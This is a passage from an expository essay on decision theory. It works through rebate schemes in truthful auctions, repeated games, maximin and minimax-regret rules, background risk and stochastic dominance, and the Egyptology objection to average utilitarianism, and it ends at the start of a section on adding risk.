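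The rebate must therefore depend only on the others' bids. In a scheme that Guo and colleagues trace to Bailey and Cavallo, each of the n bidders receives 1/n of the second-highest bid among the other bidders. A and B each receive a third of C's $30, and C receives a third of B's $60. The rebates total $40, so only $20 leaves the group. The second-highest of the other bids is never more than the second-highest bid overall, so the rebates never exceed the revenue. The amount left over is 2/n times the gap between the second and third bids. If seven more bidders joined and all bid less than $30, it would fall to $6.

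Guo and colleagues prove that any other choice of h that never runs a deficit sometimes leaves some bidder worse off than this scheme does, unless it always gives the same rebates. Rebates are not always possible, however. When a group decides whether to build something like a bridge and would split the cost equally, no choice of h that avoids a deficit gives the group at least as much as Clarke's in every case and more in some.

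Although h never affects what a participant should report, it can affect whether they take part. A flat entry fee of $40 is a permissible h, and A's best bid is still $90. But A gains only $30 from the second-price auction before the fee, so A will stay at home if that is an option.

### When the others respond

All this assumes that the others' choices stay fixed when the player changes strategy. If the players meet repeatedly, one player's choice today can change the other's choice tomorrow, and therefore tomorrow's v.

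Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma without end and discount later payoffs by a factor of γ per round. This discount factor can also stand for the chance that there will be another round. Each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Against such an opponent, a player can expect:

Always cooperate: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

Defect from now on: 5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

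Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, which means γ ≥ 0.5. At γ = 0.5, both are worth 6. The threat to defect forever is credible, because defecting is the best response to someone who will always defect.

The decomposition shows why this works. Defecting gains the player 2 today. In every later round, the remainder rises from −1 to 0.5, a gain of 1.5, but the non-strategic part falls from 4 to 0.5, a loss of 3.5. The net loss of 2 per round deters the player from defecting. Without the non-strategic part, cooperating would require −1 ≥ 1 − 0.5γ, so γ would have to be at least 4, which is impossible. Jessie and Saari (2015), in *Strategic and behavioral decomposition of games*, make the general point that the part of a game with no effect on its Nash equilibria motivates cooperative approaches such as tit-for-tat and side payments.

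Changing v therefore changes how patient the players need to be. If each player gets an extra 4 whenever the other cooperates, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If each gets 1 less whenever the other cooperates, it rises to 2/3. If each gets 2 less, mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. If the game were played only once, none of these changes would affect either player's choice.

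The threshold also depends on how the other player responds. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. A player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and then 3. Cooperating is therefore at least as good only if 3 + 3γ ≥ 5, or γ ≥ 2/3. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating after its opponent does, unlike a player who responds to one defection by defecting forever, so its opponent must be more patient for cooperation to be worthwhile.

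Repetition alone is not enough. Against someone who defects in every round regardless, v is the same whatever the player does, so the player should defect too. Both players will also defect in every round if they know which round is the last. They will defect in the last round whatever has happened before, so nothing they do in the second-last round can affect it. They will therefore defect in the second-last round too, and so on back to the first. This is the backward check for several decisions, with v irrelevant at every step.

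### When the players can make agreements

A binding agreement gives the players a new option. Suppose both can sign a contract to cooperate that takes effect only if both sign. Each then chooses between a payoff of 3 with the contract and 1 without it, rather than choosing an act against a fixed opponent. Signing raises a player's v from 0.5 to 4, so v can no longer be ignored. Players whose payoffs consisted only of the remainder would refuse to sign, because the contract would give them −1 instead of 0.5.

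Side payments work in a similar way. Suppose one player offers the other 2 units to cooperate, and a court will enforce the deal. The first player still defects and gets 5 − 2 = 3, and the second gets 0 + 2 = 2, so both do better than the 1 they each get from mutual defection. In the remainder, cooperating would lower the second player's payoff by 1 and raise the first's by only 0.5, so no payment would leave both better off.

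Agreements can also undermine a second-price auction. A pays $60, which is A's free term h and is set by B's bid. B loses the auction anyway, so it gains nothing on its own by bidding less. But if A pays B $15 to bid $30 instead of $60, A wins the item for $30. A and B are each $15 better off, and the seller receives $30 less.

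## Choice rules that do not take expectations

The proof that adding a quantity an agent cannot influence leaves its choices unchanged assumes that the agent ranks acts by expected value. This requires probabilities, and some decision-makers do not think they have any. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider energy planners in the UK who do not know whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating or to electric heat pumps. This depends on government decisions, technology and social attitudes, and Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to assign probabilities.

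Planners who do not take expectations often judge each option by its worst result. Adding a quantity that no option affects can then change their choice.

### A bonus in one state

Luce and Raiffa used a $10 bonus to illustrate the condition that adding a constant to one column of a decision table should not change the ranking of the acts. Milnor called this condition *column linearity*. Delft University of Technology lecture slides on Milnor's axioms call it *bonus invariance*.

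Two well-known rules violate it. Under *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed, the agent chooses the act whose worst result is best. Under the rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1951, the agent scores each act by a weighted average of its best and worst results. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, Hurwicz meant the rule for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities.

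Suppose act a yields 3 in both states, while act b yields 2 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. Now add 10 to both acts in state 1, so that a yields 13 or 3 and b yields 12 or 10. The acts' scores are:

| Rule | a | b | a with bonus | b with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hurwicz, with weight 0.1 on the best result | 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 10.2 |
| Expected utility, with probability 0.9 for state 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 12 | 11.8 |

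Without the bonus, the agent chooses a under maximin, Hurwicz's rule and expected utility maximisation. With the bonus, it still chooses a if it maximises expected utility, but chooses b under the other two rules.

Hurwicz's rule and expected utility give the same scores before the bonus because both put a weight of 0.9 on b's result in state 1. Under expected utility, that weight is the probability of state 1, which the bonus doesn't change, so the bonus adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to each act's score. Hurwicz's rule instead puts the weight of 0.9 on whichever result is worse. The bonus makes state 2 the worse state for both acts, so the larger weight moves there, where b is much better than a.

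The same thing can happen in the coin bet. An agent that follows maximin takes the sure $49, because the bet may pay nothing. If the agent also receives 60 units whenever the coin lands heads, the bet yields at least 60 and the sure payment may still yield only 49, so the agent bets. Adding the same constant to every result in every state doesn't change the agent's choice under any of these rules, because it raises every best and worst result equally.

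For the energy planners, the bonus could be a cost they cannot influence. Suppose that building few power stations costs 10 if homes use hydrogen and 20 if they use heat pumps, while building many costs 14 either way. A planner who minimises the worst cost builds many. But if the hydrogen future also requires a pipe network that costs 30, the worst costs become 40 for few stations and 44 for many, so the planner builds few. As Anderson and Zachary point out, the decision would depend heavily on the cost of the hydrogen network, which has nothing to do with generating capacity and is hard to estimate.

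### Regret

One solution is to compare each result only with other results in the same state. Let m(s) be the highest utility that any available act yields in state s. The *regret* of act a in that state is:

r(a, s) = m(s) − u(a, s)

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, prefers to call this quantity "loss", because "regret" could suggest that the agent always finds out what it missed. In the example, a has regrets of 0 and 7 in the two states, and b has regrets of 1 and 0. The bonus does not change these figures, because it raises u(a, s) and m(s) by the same amount.

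If the agent has probabilities, it can average its regret over the states:

E(r | a) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × (m(s) − u(a, s))

= the sum of P(s) × m(s), minus E(u | a)

The first term in the last line is the same for every act, so the act with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected utility. If state 1 has probability 0.9, the first term is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.7, so the expected regrets are 3.7 − 3 = 0.7 for a and 3.7 − 2.8 = 0.9 for b. Regret is utility with its sign reversed, plus a term that depends on the state and the option set but not on the chosen act.

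This equivalence fails if the act changes the probabilities of the states. The student from the earlier example has a 90% chance of passing her exam if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If passing is worth 10 and studying costs 1, studying has an expected utility of 8 and not studying has 2. But if the states are "pass" and "fail", she is better off by 1 in each state if she doesn't study. Her expected regret is therefore 1 for studying and 0 for not studying, so minimising it would lead her not to study, which is the worse choice.

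Savage proposed *minimax regret* in 1951. The rule uses regret without probabilities, and the agent chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. In the example this is b, with or without the bonus, because its largest regret is 1 and a's is 7. The energy planner builds many power stations whatever the hydrogen network costs, because the largest regret is 4 from building many and 6 from building few.

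Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the worst regret gave 0.329. The regret rule's average was close to the lowest possible, 0.325, which comes from always choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

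### How an extra act changes the choice

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an act can change the choice between the existing ones. Suppose the agent can also choose act c, which yields 12 in state 1 and −5 in state 2:

| | Utility in states 1 and 2 | Regrets without c | Regrets with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 3, 3 | 0, 7 | 9, 7 |
| Act b | 2, 10 | 1, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Act c | 12, −5 | | 0, 15 |

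Without c, the agent chooses b. With c available, the largest regrets are 9, 10 and 15, so the agent chooses a.

Minimax regret applies maximin after subtracting the best payoff in each column. Adding c increases the number subtracted in state 1 from 3 to 12, and such a shift can change how maximin ranks a and b. It doesn't change their ranking by expected regret, because adding c raises the expected regret of both by 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

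Anderson and Zachary warn that companies could exploit this when a planner chooses among their projects. A company that wanted the planner to choose a could also submit c, knowing that the planner would reject it.

Comparing the acts two at a time does not solve the problem. In the example, a loses to b, with a largest regret of 7 against 1, and to c, with 9 against 8, yet it wins when all three are available. Luce and Raiffa give a case in which no act beats both of the others. The first act beats the second, with a largest regret of 5 against 10, the second beats the third, with 6 against 8, and the third beats the first, with 5 against 9.

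An extra option can justify changing one's choice if it provides information. Luce and Raiffa imagine a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon because he doesn't trust the steak. The waiter then mentions that snails and frog's legs are available. The man dislikes both, but he switches to steak because he thinks only good restaurants serve such things. An agent that maximises expected utility could do the same, because the new options raise its probability that the restaurant is good. Under minimax regret, the choice can change even if the new option provides no information about which state is true.

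### Which conditions are compatible?

Milnor compared these rules with the *equal-probability rule*, under which an agent that knows nothing about the states treats them as equally likely and maximises expected utility. Luce and Raiffa reproduce the results, which include the following:

| Condition | Equal-probability rule | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant to one column does not change the ranking | yes | no | no | yes |
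| Adding an act does not change the ranking of the others | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Duplicating a column does not change the ranking | no | yes | yes | yes |

Milnor proved that only the equal-probability rule satisfies the first two conditions along with three basic ones, as Maskin also reports. The basic conditions are that the rule ranks all acts consistently, does not depend on the names of the acts and states, and ranks one act above another if it is better in every state.

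The example shows how the proof works. Act b yields 2 in the first state and 10 in the second, and a new act yields 6 in both. Subtracting 2 from the first column and 6 from the second leaves 0 and 4 for b, and 4 and 0 for the new act. The rows now differ only in how the states are labelled, so the acts must tie. By column linearity, they also tied before the subtraction. A certain 6 is better than a certain 3, so b ranks above a, as it does by expected payoff when each state has probability one half.

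Luce and Raiffa describe a related result for an agent that may have some information about the states. If the agent meets a similar list of conditions, there is a fixed set of probabilities under which every act it chooses has the highest expected utility. So an agent that ignores both column bonuses and extra acts comes very close to maximising expected utility, even if it never uses probabilities to choose.

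A drawback of the equal-probability rule is that it depends on how one divides up the states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, compares an option that yields 8 or 2 with one that yields 1 or 7. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4. But if we split the second state in two without changing any payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes an investor who divides a state according to whether there is life on Mars, then changes the investment after learning there is none.

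Gustafsson argues that every plausible rule for agents without probabilities depends on how one divides the states. An agent with real probabilities does not have this problem, because splitting a state also splits its probability. Suppose three acts yield (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) in three states. If duplicate states don't matter, we can merge the last two states when comparing the first two acts. The results are then (2, 1) and (1, 2), which tie because they differ only in the names of the states. The second and third acts tie for the same reason. The first and third must then tie too, although the third is better in one state and worse in none. They do tie under maximin and Hurwicz's rule, because they have the same best and worst results.

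### Must a rational agent ignore the bonus?

In *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, Puppe and Schlag (2006) write that column linearity "has little intuitive appeal" as an axiom. They replace it with a condition about risks the agent cannot avoid. Luce and Raiffa credit a similar condition to the statistician Herman Rubin and note that it implies column linearity.

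Suppose the agent must choose between a and b before someone tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a yields 6 in both states, and b yields 4 in state 1 and 20 in state 2. If it lands tails, the agent gets 20 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, whichever act it chose. Its choice matters only after heads, so it should choose as though heads were certain.

Averaged over the coin, a is worth 13 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, and b is worth 12 and 10, which are the figures with the bonus. If tails instead paid 0 in both states, the averages would be 3 and 3 for a, and 2 and 10 for b, which are the figures without the bonus. In both cases the agent should choose as it would on heads, so the bonus should make no difference to its choice.

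An agent that follows maximin violates this condition. Before the toss, it prefers b, which is worth at least 10, to a, which may be worth only 3. The plan matters only if the coin lands heads, but if the agent can reconsider then, it prefers a, which guarantees 6 instead of 4, and so wants to abandon its plan.

A cautious person might object that giving more weight to the worse state is reasonable, and that the bonus changes which state is worse. Luce and Raiffa answer that this reasoning needs some limit. If one act yields 500 or −0.01 and another yields 100 or 0, someone who considers only the worse state will choose the second, giving up 400 units in one state to avoid losing a hundredth of a unit in the other.

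Defenders of maximin can reply that they care about the worst total result, including any bonus. Without probabilities, they cannot say whether gaining 7 in state 2 would make up for losing 1 in state 1, but they can compare what each act guarantees. The bonus is relevant to them because it raises b's guarantee from 2 to 10 and leaves a's at 3.

This position is consistent, but thinking of the numbers as money can make it seem more plausible than it is. A cash bonus in state 1 could reasonably make someone worry more about state 2, where they would now be poorer than in state 1. But the numbers here are utilities, which should already reflect how much each extra pound matters. Savage thought a minimax rule was defensible only if it used regret, and by 1972 he listed minimax rules in general among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

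Caring only about the worst total result is hardest to defend when one state is worse than another whatever the agent does. Puppe and Schlag give the example of a firm that may face a recession or a boom. One plan yields 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and the other yields 1 and 10. Because every result in a recession is worse than every result in a boom, a firm that follows maximin compares only the recession results and chooses the second plan. If the firm also received a large enough bonus in recessions, which it could not influence, booms would become the worse state. The firm would then compare only the boom results and choose the first plan.

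## Adding to wealth instead of utility

Suppose an act leaves an agent with wealth x, and the agent also receives an amount of money z that it cannot influence. The agent then maximises the expectation of u(x + z), whereas the earlier proof was about adding v to utility, which gives u(x) + v. For most utility functions, z can change the agent's choice. This difference did not arise in the coin bet because utility there equalled dollars, so u(x + z) was the same as u(x) + z.

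### A bet that only a richer agent accepts

Suppose the agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that doubling its wealth always adds the same amount of utility. It has 10 and is offered a bet with equal chances of winning 10 and losing 6. The logarithms of two numbers add up to the logarithm of their product, so we can compare the options by multiplying the agent's final wealth in the two outcomes. Betting gives 20 × 4 = 80 and refusing gives 10 × 10 = 100. The agent therefore refuses, although the bet gains 2 on average.

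Now suppose the agent has 100 more, whatever it chooses. Betting gives 120 × 104 = 12,480 and refusing gives 110 × 110 = 12,100, so it accepts the bet. In general, it accepts only if its wealth w is above 15, because that is when (w + 10)(w − 6) = w² + 4w − 60 is greater than w².

This is consistent with the proof, because the agent can influence how much utility the extra 100 adds, even though it cannot influence the 100 itself. Receiving the 100 has the same effect as adding v = u(x + 100) − u(x) to utility, which depends on x. With natural logarithms, E(v) is 2.525 if the agent bets and 2.398 if it refuses, because extra money adds the most utility when the agent has just lost. The difference of 0.127 is larger than the 0.112 by which refusing was ahead, so the agent bets.

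An agent's *background wealth* is the money it has or may receive regardless of its choice. Both the amount of this money and uncertainty about it can affect what the agent chooses. An agent with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 16 accepts the bet, since 26 × 10 = 260 is more than 16 × 16 = 256. Suppose a separate coin toss will also add or subtract 5. Each option now has four equally likely results, with products of 31 × 15 × 21 × 5 = 48,825 for betting and 21 × 21 × 11 × 11 = 53,361 for refusing. The agent now refuses, although the second toss averages zero and is independent of the bet.

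### The exponential exception

Background wealth drops out for an agent with exponential utility:

u(x) = −e^(−x/r)

Here r is a positive number that measures how much risk the agent tolerates. Adding z to wealth multiplies this utility by e^(−z/r). If z is independent of what the agent's acts yield, then

E(u(x + z) | a) = E(e^(−z/r)) × E(u(x) | a)

With exponential utility −e^(−x/r), adding a fixed amount of wealth w multiplies the expected utility of every act by e^(−w/r). This factor is positive and the same for every act, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, an agent with r = 10 refuses an even-odds bet to win 10 or lose 6 however rich it is, and an agent with r = 20 always accepts it. Agents accept the bet if r is above about 15.3 and refuse it if r is lower.

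Unlike the result for additions to utility, this one requires independence. Suppose the agent with r = 10 will also lose 8 if the coin lands on the side that wins the bet, and gain 8 if it lands on the other. The agent now accepts the bet because it works as insurance: accepting leaves the agent 2 ahead either way, while refusing means it will either gain or lose 8.

As Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) note in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, an agent that maximises expected utility and ignores all independent background risks must have exponential utility. Linear utility is the limiting case as risk aversion approaches zero. Economists who infer attitudes to risk from insurance choices often assume exponential utility because it lets them ignore a household's wealth, which they often cannot observe.

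### Noise that makes one option dominant

Background wealth can also lead very different agents to make the same choice. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) gives the example of a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails and another that pays $1 if it lands heads. The first ticket dominates, even though it does worse if the coin lands heads, because both give an even chance of at least $1 and only the first gives any chance of $2. Anyone who wants more money and doesn't care which side of the coin brings it should choose the first ticket, whatever their attitude to risk.

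In most pairs of gambles, neither stochastically dominates the other. The bet of +10 or −6 does not dominate refusing it, because it lowers the chance of ending with at least 0 from certainty to one half. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) prove that if X has a higher mean than Y, some independent background risk Z makes X + Z stochastically dominate Y + Z.

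The bet shows why. Pick any target s for final wealth, and let Z be the agent's wealth if it refuses. Accepting helps the agent reach s if Z falls short by no more than 10 and the bet wins. It makes the agent miss s if Z would have met the target with less than 6 to spare and the bet loses. The chance of reaching s therefore changes by

0.5 × P(s − 10 ≤ Z < s) − 0.5 × P(s ≤ Z < s + 6)

If Z is spread widely and evenly around s, the first range is more likely than the second because it is wider. The same reasoning works for any two gambles. The changes over all targets add up to the difference between the gambles' means, here 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. A widely spread Z averages the gains at some targets with the losses at others, so the change at each target has the same sign as the total.

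Making this work at every target, including very low ones, is difficult. If Z has a lowest possible value, accepting the bet makes an even lower result possible, so accepting cannot dominate. A normal distribution has no lowest value, but far into its left tail the probability rises so steeply that Z is more likely to fall in the 6 units above a target than in the 10 units below it. Z therefore needs thicker tails, which shrink no faster than exponentially.

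Pomatto and colleagues construct a Z that is usually normal but occasionally includes extra terms that thicken its tails. For a bet with equal chances of winning $12 or losing $10, their Z is normal 99% of the time and has a standard deviation of $3,525. They consider this plausible for someone who might lose their job or whose house might change in value.

The theorem also applies to payment schemes like those of Groves. Suppose a scheme makes honest reporting best for participants who care only about their average payoff, but a cautious participant might prefer to lie. The organiser can add a suitable random amount to each payment, independent of the reports and averaging zero. Honest reporting then dominates every lie, so it is best for cautious and reckless participants alike. The organiser's expected revenue is unchanged, though cautious people may need compensation to take part. Groves's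 own schemes don't need the random amount, because honesty is already best whatever the others report.

### When must an agent take expectations?

Pomatto and colleagues use their theorem to prove something close to the reverse of the linearity argument. Let C assign a value to every gamble whose *moments* are all finite, meaning that the averages of its size, its square, its cube and so on are finite. Suppose that:

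- C gives a certain $1 the value 1.
- If X dominates Y, then C(X) is at least C(Y).
- If X and Y are independent, then C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

Then C must be the expected value. To see why, suppose X has a higher mean than Y, and choose a Z that makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. The second condition gives C(X + Z) ≥ C(Y + Z). By the third, C(X) + C(Z) ≥ C(Y) + C(Z), so C(X) ≥ C(Y). The conditions also imply that C of a guaranteed sum is the sum itself. Comparing X with guaranteed sums just above and just below its mean therefore shows that C(X) equals the mean.

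Both main conditions, respecting dominance and being additive across independent gambles, are necessary. The median, the result that a gamble is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, respects dominance but is not additive. A ticket with a 40% chance of $1 has a median of $0, but two independent tickets have a 64% chance of paying at least $1, so their combined median is $1. The mean minus a multiple of the variance is additive across independent gambles but violates dominance. A free one-in-ten chance of $100 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900, so if the multiple is 0.05, its value is −35, which ranks it below getting nothing.

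Because expectations are linear, an agent that takes expectations can value separate quantities one at a time and ignore those its choice does not affect. The new result is that an agent that values independent gambles one at a time and respects dominance must take expectations. This is only a partial converse, because it assumes the agent respects dominance and requires it to put a finite value on gambles with thick tails.

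The second restriction matters a great deal. If C only has to cover *bounded* gambles, whose gains and losses have fixed limits, the proof fails because Z cannot be bounded in general. Mu and colleagues show which other valuations then become possible. One is the certain sum that an agent with exponential utility considers as good as the gamble:

−r × ln E(e^(−x/r))

For r = 10, the bet of +10 or −6 is worth about −0.91. A negative r gives the valuation of an agent that likes risk. The value approaches the gamble's worst possible result as r approaches zero from above, and its best as r approaches zero from below, so maximin and Hurwicz's rule also qualify. They failed the earlier test because a bonus in one state is not independent of the acts' results. Every valuation that meets the conditions is a weighted average of values from this family, including the mean. For example, an agent could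 average −0.91 with the mean of 2, value the bet at about 0.55, and accept it at any level of wealth. Such an agent ignores independent background risk although it does not maximise the expectation of any utility function.

These alternatives fail on the wider set of gambles because thick tails give them infinite values. Requiring the values to add up for dependent gambles as well as independent ones also rules them out, leaving only the mean, even for bounded gambles.

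### How much background risk is enough?

The Z in the first theorem is chosen for a particular pair of gambles. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) prove that any background risk with a thick enough left tail works, and they calculate how large it has to be.

Suppose background wealth follows a *Laplace distribution*, which has a central peak and falls away exponentially on both sides, by a factor of e for every λ dollars. Far out on the left, the condition for the bet of +10 or −6 to be dominant becomes:

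e^(−10/λ) + e^(6/λ) ≤ 2

An agent with exponential utility and r = λ accepts the bet under the same condition, which holds if λ is at least 15.3 (a standard deviation of about 22). The general theorem is that a bet with a positive mean is dominant if its *riskiness* is no greater than the *size* of the background risk. The riskiness of a bet is the value of r at which an exponential agent is indifferent to it. The size of the background risk measures how slowly its probability density rises from the left, and for a Laplace distribution it equals λ.

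The table gives standard deviations of background wealth large enough to make various even bets dominant. The logistic distribution is bell-shaped with exponential tails. The normal distribution's tails are too thin for this, so the last column assumes that wealth averages $100,000 and cannot fall below zero, for example because of bankruptcy.

| Gain or loss | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with a floor |
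|---|---|---|---|
| $11 or $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| $110 or $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $550 or $500 | $7,785 | $9,984 | $23,526 |
| $1,100 or $1,000 | $15,569 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

The theorem is consistent with the exponential exception, which holds only when expected utility is finite. An exponential agent with r = 10 refuses the bet of +10 or −6 at every level of wealth, yet Laplace background risk with λ = 16 makes accepting dominant. Under that risk, E(e^(−z/r)) is infinite, so the agent's expected utility is minus infinity whether it bets or not and cannot rank the two choices. If the background risk has thin tails, both expectations are finite and the agent still refuses.

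### Why people refuse small bets

Many people face far more background risk than these bets require. Mu and colleagues estimate that $100,000 in an American index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Yet in a survey of bank clients with a median wealth of over $10 million, reported by Barberis, Huang and Thaler in 2006, 71% turned down a hypothetical 50-50 bet to win $550 or lose $500.

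Ordinary risk aversion is a poor explanation for refusing small bets. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth below $300,000, then at any wealth below $290,000 they must also turn down an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000. Theories in which losses hurt more than equal gains please can explain why someone refuses the small bet but accepts the large one, if the person considers each bet alone. But if the person adds the bet to their other risks, the theorem applies to these theories too, as long as the theories respect dominance.

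So someone who refuses the bet either chooses a dominated option or does not combine the bet with their other risks. Mu and colleagues think the second, which economists call *narrow framing*, is more likely. Narrow framing also fits Gneezy and Potters's experiment, in which people staked more when they saw only the combined result of three rounds. The survey is weaker evidence, since the bet was hypothetical and people were not asked how they decided.

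Narrow framing can be costly. Suppose someone prefers a certain $49 to the coin bet, but prefers an even chance of losing $100 or nothing to a certain loss of $49. Many people have preferences like these, avoiding risk with gains but taking risks to avoid losses. Someone who faces both choices and follows these preferences ends up either $51 behind or $49 ahead. Choosing the other option each time would have left them either $49 behind or $51 ahead, which is $2 better in both cases.

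The same thing can happen in a company. One employee cautiously turns down an even bet of +10 or −6, while another recklessly accepts an even bet of +5 or −7. The company ends up with the second bet when it could have had the first. *Monotone Additive Statistics* proves that, under mild conditions, separate choices are guaranteed to avoid dominated results only if everyone uses the same valuation from the family described above. An agent that always goes by the mean can therefore make each choice in isolation without risking a dominated result.

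### Dominance as a complete theory of choice

The philosopher Tarsney independently discovered that background risk can create stochastic dominance, and used this result to propose a replacement for expected utility theory. Under this proposal, an act is rationally permissible if and only if no other available act stochastically dominates it.

Without background uncertainty, this would permit almost any attitude to risk. Someone could choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first gives a better chance of saving at least 10. But people who care about the total value in the world do not know how much value there is apart from their own choice, and this unknown amount plays the role of Z.

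Suppose the quantity the agent cannot influence follows a Laplace distribution with a 95% chance of being within 500 lives of its centre. An act will cause one death with probability 0.5, save two lives with probability p, and otherwise do nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.2523. Stochastic dominance therefore requires nearly the same choices as expected value.

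An act with a small chance of an enormous gain can have positive expected value without being dominant. If the act might save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive when p is above 0.00025, but it is dominant only when p is above about 0.0030. Between these values, the agent may choose either way. More generally, if the alternative is to save s lives for certain, a long shot can be dominant only if its chance of success is above roughly s divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution, however many lives it might save. Tarsney thinks this width should be at least a billion lives. If it is a billion, nobody would have to give up saving 10 people for a long shot whose chance of success is much smaller than one in 100 million.

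Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to replace expected value entirely with a rule that leaves so many choices open, but would keep dominance as a backup for when expected values fail. Another objection is that the proposal makes an agent's obligations depend on things it cannot affect. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls it very odd that uncertainty about a planet 500 light-years away could affect what we should do on Earth. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, counts it against a theory if its rankings depend on remote events, such as those in ancient Egypt, or differ from the rankings we know we would reach if we learned more.

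Both complaints apply to Tarsney's proposal. The agent must accept the gamble with p = 0.26 while it does not know how much value there is elsewhere, but if it learned the exact amount, it would be free to refuse, whatever that amount was.

If one act dominates another without background risk, however, it still does so when any independent background risk is added. No background risk can make an act dominate one with a higher mean. Background uncertainty can therefore make an optional act required, but it cannot reverse a requirement, whereas a bonus in one state reversed the choice under maximin.

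Tarsney has since defended the permissive part of the view in another way. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that rejecting every trade of a sure good for a tiny chance of a vastly greater one requires giving up some very plausible principles. According to the EA Forum's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney thinks people who find such trades fanatical should instead accept that preferences can be incomplete, and so be neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical.

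## Value elsewhere in the world

Any one choice leaves most of the value in the world unchanged. Nobody here can improve or worsen the lives of the ancient Egyptians, or of people in distant galaxies, if there are any. An agent that maximises expected total value can ignore such *background value* as long as its expectation is finite. But under several ethical theories that rank outcomes in other ways, the welfare of the ancient Egyptians affects what people should do today.

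### The Egyptology objection

Under average utilitarianism, one outcome is better than another if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. Suppose 100 people lived in the past, 100 people live now with a welfare of 40 each, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of 30.

| Welfare of each past person | Average without the child | Average with the child |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 25.02 |
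| 40 | 40 | 39.95 |

Under average utilitarianism, having a child can make the world better if past people were badly off and worse if they did well, even though the child's life and everyone else's present life are the same. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, though it is often attributed to Derek Parfit, who made it in 1984. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, quotes Parfit's remark that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

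The couple's choice can change the number of people the Egyptians' total welfare is divided by, but not the total itself. If every option led to the same number of people, the Egyptians would add the same amount to every average and so would not affect how the options rank. For example, raising the welfare of all 100 present people by 1 raises the average by 0.5, whatever the Egyptians' welfare was.

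Other theories face similar objections. An egalitarian who cares about inequality across all of history also needs to know how the Egyptians lived. If people's welfare depends on whether their desires come true, then whether to light a candle in a Roman general's tomb may depend on whether he wanted candles there. The candle case is less troubling because, on this theory, the choice affects the general's welfare.

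Total utilitarianism avoids the objection. The child adds 30 to total welfare in both rows of the table.

### Why separable value adds up

Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, states the principle behind the objection using an operation ⊕ that combines two outcomes into one world. According to *separability for outcomes*, for any A, B and C:

A is at least as good as B if and only if A ⊕ C is at least as good as B ⊕ C.

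Let A be the present population with the child, B the present population without it, and C the past population of 100 people with a welfare of 10. Without C, the child lowers the average from 40 to about 39.9, so B is better than A under average utilitarianism. But A with C is better than B with C, which violates the principle.

With a few other assumptions, separability for outcomes implies that value is additive, so that the value of A ⊕ C is the value of A plus the value of C. The textbook chapter *Separability* describes a theorem that Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 and that explains most of this. Suppose someone ranks lists, such as lists of people's welfare. The ranking is *strongly separable* if the comparison between two lists never depends on the entries they share. Debreu proved that, if at least three positions matter, a complete and transitive ranking is strongly separable exactly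 when one can score each entry and rank the lists by their total scores. (Infinitely large sets of lists require a further technical condition.)

We can apply this to ethics by giving each possible person a position in the list, with "does not exist" as one of the possible entries. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, the same scoring rule applies to everyone. If a world with only one person is better when that person is better off, the score rises with welfare. The value of a world is then the sum of everyone's scores.

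The score need not equal welfare, so total utilitarianism is only one of the remaining theories. The score could rise more slowly at high levels of welfare, which gives priority to the worse off. It could also be welfare minus 35, in which case the child would make the world worse by 5. The couple can ignore the Egyptians under all these theories.

### Adding risk

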